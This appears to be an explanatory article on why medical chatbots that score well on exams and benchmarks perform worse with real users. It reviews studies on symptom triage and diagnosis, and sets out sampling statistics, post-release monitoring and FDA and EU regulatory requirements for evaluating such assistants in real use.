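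A symptom that goes unmentioned is also more likely to be present in a chat than in a test case. Doctors who write a test case include the symptoms that matter, so a model can treat an unmentioned symptom as absent. Suppose that 5% of people who write to a chatbot about a headache had it start suddenly, and 40% of those people don't say so. Then about 2% of the messages that don't mention a sudden start come from people who had one, compared with none of the test cases. If u is the symptom and x is the message, p(u | x) has shifted between the test and the chat.

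Missing information may not explain this whole drop. The researchers asked for all relevant conditions when they tested the models alone, while some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" The models were also inconsistent. Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that "very, very small words make very big differences." Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar messages, and GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

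The further drop, from 69% to about a third, happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were shorter, but only 39% of the conditions on them were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. Telling the model more about the patient wouldn't fix this by itself.

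The participants were not ill, so it is hard to know how large either problem is in real life. Someone with a stiff neck might be more likely to mention it than someone who has only read about one, but might also be too frightened to describe it well.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Two cheaper tests would not have predicted these results. For the first, the researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared the models' scores with the participants' results for each combination of model and case. The exam score was higher than participants' success at naming conditions in all 30 combinations, and higher than their success at choosing an action in 26. In several combinations, the model scored above 80% on the exam while participants scored below 20%. The scores were also largely uncorrelated, so a developer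 could not have predicted participants' results by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam score.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right action in 57.3% of 300 conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. The simulation therefore reproduced part of the fall from 95%, perhaps because the instructions asked for short messages in everyday language. But it did not show which cases real users would find difficult. If simulated patients did 30 points better at choosing an action in one case than in another, real users of GPT-4o did only about 10 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

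### Newer models

The three models are now old, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Most tests of newer models leave out the human user. One such test, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, covers questions about breathing problems. In 50 responses to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough 4 times, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 times and Grok 4.1 11 times.

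The best-known test of this kind examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) found that it underestimated the urgency of emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%). But the 64 responses came from four written cases, each in 16 versions, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned asthma attacks. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as strokes.

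The prompts in that test also made the model answer with one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergencies to six newer models. The measured error rate was 17% with the original prompt and 50% when the cases were rewritten in a patient's voice and the models could answer freely. In every free-text error, the model had recommended being seen the same day, which counted as too slow. In 60% of the free-text answers, the model asked the patient to check or report something and made its advice to seek more urgent care depend on the result. That is a sensible way to deal with a missing variable, but a single-message test can't show whether people would check or what they would do next.

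People are unlikely to be able to tell from a model's stated confidence that its answer is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), every message contained all the facts needed to judge its urgency, and the typical message was 564 words long. The chatbots still underestimated the urgency of 23 emergencies, and rated their confidence as high each time.

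Developers can also train a model to ask for missing information. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes training on simulated patients whose first message gives minimal, partial or full information, in proportions informed by about 11,000 real conversations. At random points, the developers instruct the assistant to ask about what the patient left out. This makes the training data more like real use, but the Oxford results are a reason to test such a model on real people too.

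### Studies with real patients

Google's AMIE is a medical chatbot that interviews patients. It tracks possible diagnoses and missing information, uses both to choose its next question, and gives the patient a summary to correct. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. For the 98 who then saw a doctor, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%.

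These results are encouraging for a system that asks questions, but the study had no comparison group, and its patients differed from the general public. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Patients also had to use a device other than a phone. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and only 140 eligible patients agreed to take part. The final diagnoses used to score AMIE are also uncertain. No test confirmed them in 52 of the 98 cases, and AMIE's list may have influenced them because the patients' doctors received it before the appointment.

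In a much larger experiment, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) randomised patients' access to a chatbot before more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital. Patients with access could choose whether to use it. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%.

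A developer could have learned from the chatbot's answers that it favored tests, but not how much it would change care. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, and the effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. The same chatbot would probably have different effects at a hospital where patients were more willing to use it or doctors were less open to their input. Chen and colleagues can't say whether patients were better off, because the experiment doesn't show which of the missing prescriptions were needed.

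Results also depend on the users. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical training may help people decide what to tell a model and which suggestions to believe, but it isn't always enough. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, teams with a language model made no better decisions in simulated emergencies, and observers suspected that poorly worded prompts were part of the reason.

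### Comparing three checks

A company or hospital that wants to offer such an assistant has three main ways to estimate how well it will work.

| Check | What it requires | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Questions with known answers | Accuracy on those questions | Real users write and decide differently |
| Worst-case bound | Labelled source cases, unlabelled target texts and assumed strengths for the omitted variables | An upper limit on the error in use | Depends on the assumptions |
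| Labelled target sample | Real cases from the place of use, with the right answers | Accuracy in that place at that time | Slow, sometimes impossible, and soon out of date |

The worst-case bound from the earlier section would have been little help with the Oxford cases. The models alone failed to name a relevant condition 5% of the time, while participants using them failed at least 65% of the time. Even if test cases and chats had looked alike to the model, a developer would have had to assume a strength of about 2.7 to cover that gap, nearly eight times the true value in the complaints classifier example. It is hard to see why a developer would have assumed so much. The bound's stability assumption also fails here, because the test scored the model's answer while the experiment scored a person's decision.

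A random sample of real cases needs no theory about what is missing. Whatever users leave out of their messages, and however they misread the replies, the sample includes these problems about as often as they occur. It can also be fairly small. If an assistant leads to the right decision in a share p of n independent cases, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02

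With 400 labelled cases and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 84%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. This calculation assumes the cases are independent, so ten chats from each of 40 patients would give a less precise estimate than one chat from each of 400. The test of ChatGPT Health has the same problem, because its 64 emergency responses came from variations on four cases.

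Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. If 2% of users have an emergency, a sample of 400 contains about eight of them, and getting all eight wrong would lower accuracy by only 2 percentage points. A random sample would need about 5,000 cases to include 100 emergencies. A developer can reduce that number by including more cases that look urgent and giving each of them less weight in the overall average. Safety records are also limited by small samples. Doctors watched all of AMIE's conversations and never had to stop one, but with 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%.

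### When a labelled sample isn't available

Before release, a new product has no users to sample. Bean and colleagues recommend starting with tests in which people work through invented cases, as they did, and moving to more realistic conditions once the results are good. A small supervised trial like AMIE's can follow later.

After release, it is easy to collect conversations, but it may be hard to learn what the right answers were. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a public website that advises people how urgently they need care. The logs include symptoms, the advice given and what users said they would do next. Someone would have to follow up with the users to find out whether the advice was right.

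The labels that do arrive can be misleading, because people whom a chatbot sends to hospital usually get a diagnosis, while many of those it tells to stay at home never do. Suppose it sends 100 of 400 users to hospital and is right about 90 of them. Of the 300 it tells to stay at home, 30 need urgent care. Its accuracy is 90% in both groups, but a developer who uses only hospital records will see the 10 unnecessary visits and few of the 30 dangerous mistakes. A useful sample therefore has to include people who didn't seek care. The developer could, for example, telephone a random selection of them a few days later.

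Labels also take time to collect. Brodeur and colleagues waited eight weeks after each appointment before establishing the final diagnosis, and recruiting 100 patients took from April to November 2025. Halfway through, they replaced the model behind AMIE with a faster one, so their result averages over two systems. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in a journal in February 2026, by which time OpenAI had released a dedicated health product. A labelled sample describes one version of a system and one group of users, so the developer needs a new sample when either changes.

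### Records, groups and monitoring

A developer can make these samples more useful by recording where each case came from, as with the hospital notes. For a public assistant, the record would include the model version, the language, the website or clinic that sent the user, and whether the user is writing about themselves or someone else. If accuracy later falls, the developer can check whether it fell only for one version or one clinic. Without these records, the developer could mistake a change in the mix of users for a fault in the model.

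Separate results for each site and user group matter because a good average can hide a group that the assistant serves badly, but they require more data. If a group has 40 of the 400 cases, its standard error is 6.3 percentage points at 80% accuracy, so a real drop to 70% could easily go unnoticed. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white patients in how often ChatGPT Health underestimated urgency, but their data were compatible with anything from 8 percentage points fewer errors for Black patients to 14 points more. A developer should decide in advance how many cases to collect for each group that matters, instead of relying on the number in a general sample.

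Developers can monitor an assistant after release with frequent automatic checks and occasional labelled samples. The automatic checks might track how long users' messages are, how often people answer follow-up questions and how often the assistant recommends emergency care. A shift in these measures can show up within days, but the checks miss a change in what users leave out unless it also affects the messages or the advice, so the labelled samples are still necessary. With two samples of 400, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points, so accuracy has to fall by about 5.5 points before the change is clearly more than chance. Detecting smaller changes requires labelling more cases each time.

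### What regulators ask for

American and European regulators are both moving towards this kind of monitoring, but much of it isn't yet a legal duty. In September 2025 the FDA, the US medical regulator, asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of medical devices that use AI in real-world use. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, notes the agency's interest in performance drift and in "detecting changes in input and output". In Compliance's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists other topics, including what should trigger a response and how people interact with the AI. The request creates no new obligations.

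The EU's AI Act goes further by classing most medical devices that contain AI as high-risk and requiring their makers to monitor them after release, according to the law firm DLA Piper. These duties aren't in force yet. An amendment moves their starting date for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028, according to another law firm, Cooley. The EU's governments adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026, leaving only its signature and publication, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Until the new duties start, makers must still follow the EU's existing device regulations, which have their own rules on monitoring after release.

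The amendment could also make it easier to collect a labelled sample before release. Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) reports that the European Commission's original proposal allowed makers to test certain high-risk systems, including medical devices, in real-world conditions at any time before putting them on the market.

These rules may not cover the chatbots that most people use. Chen and colleagues point out that general-purpose models don't go through the regulatory review required before a medical product can be sold, even though OpenAI reports that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that consumer health chatbots may need requirements like those for medical devices, because people use them to decide how urgently they need care despite the disclaimers.
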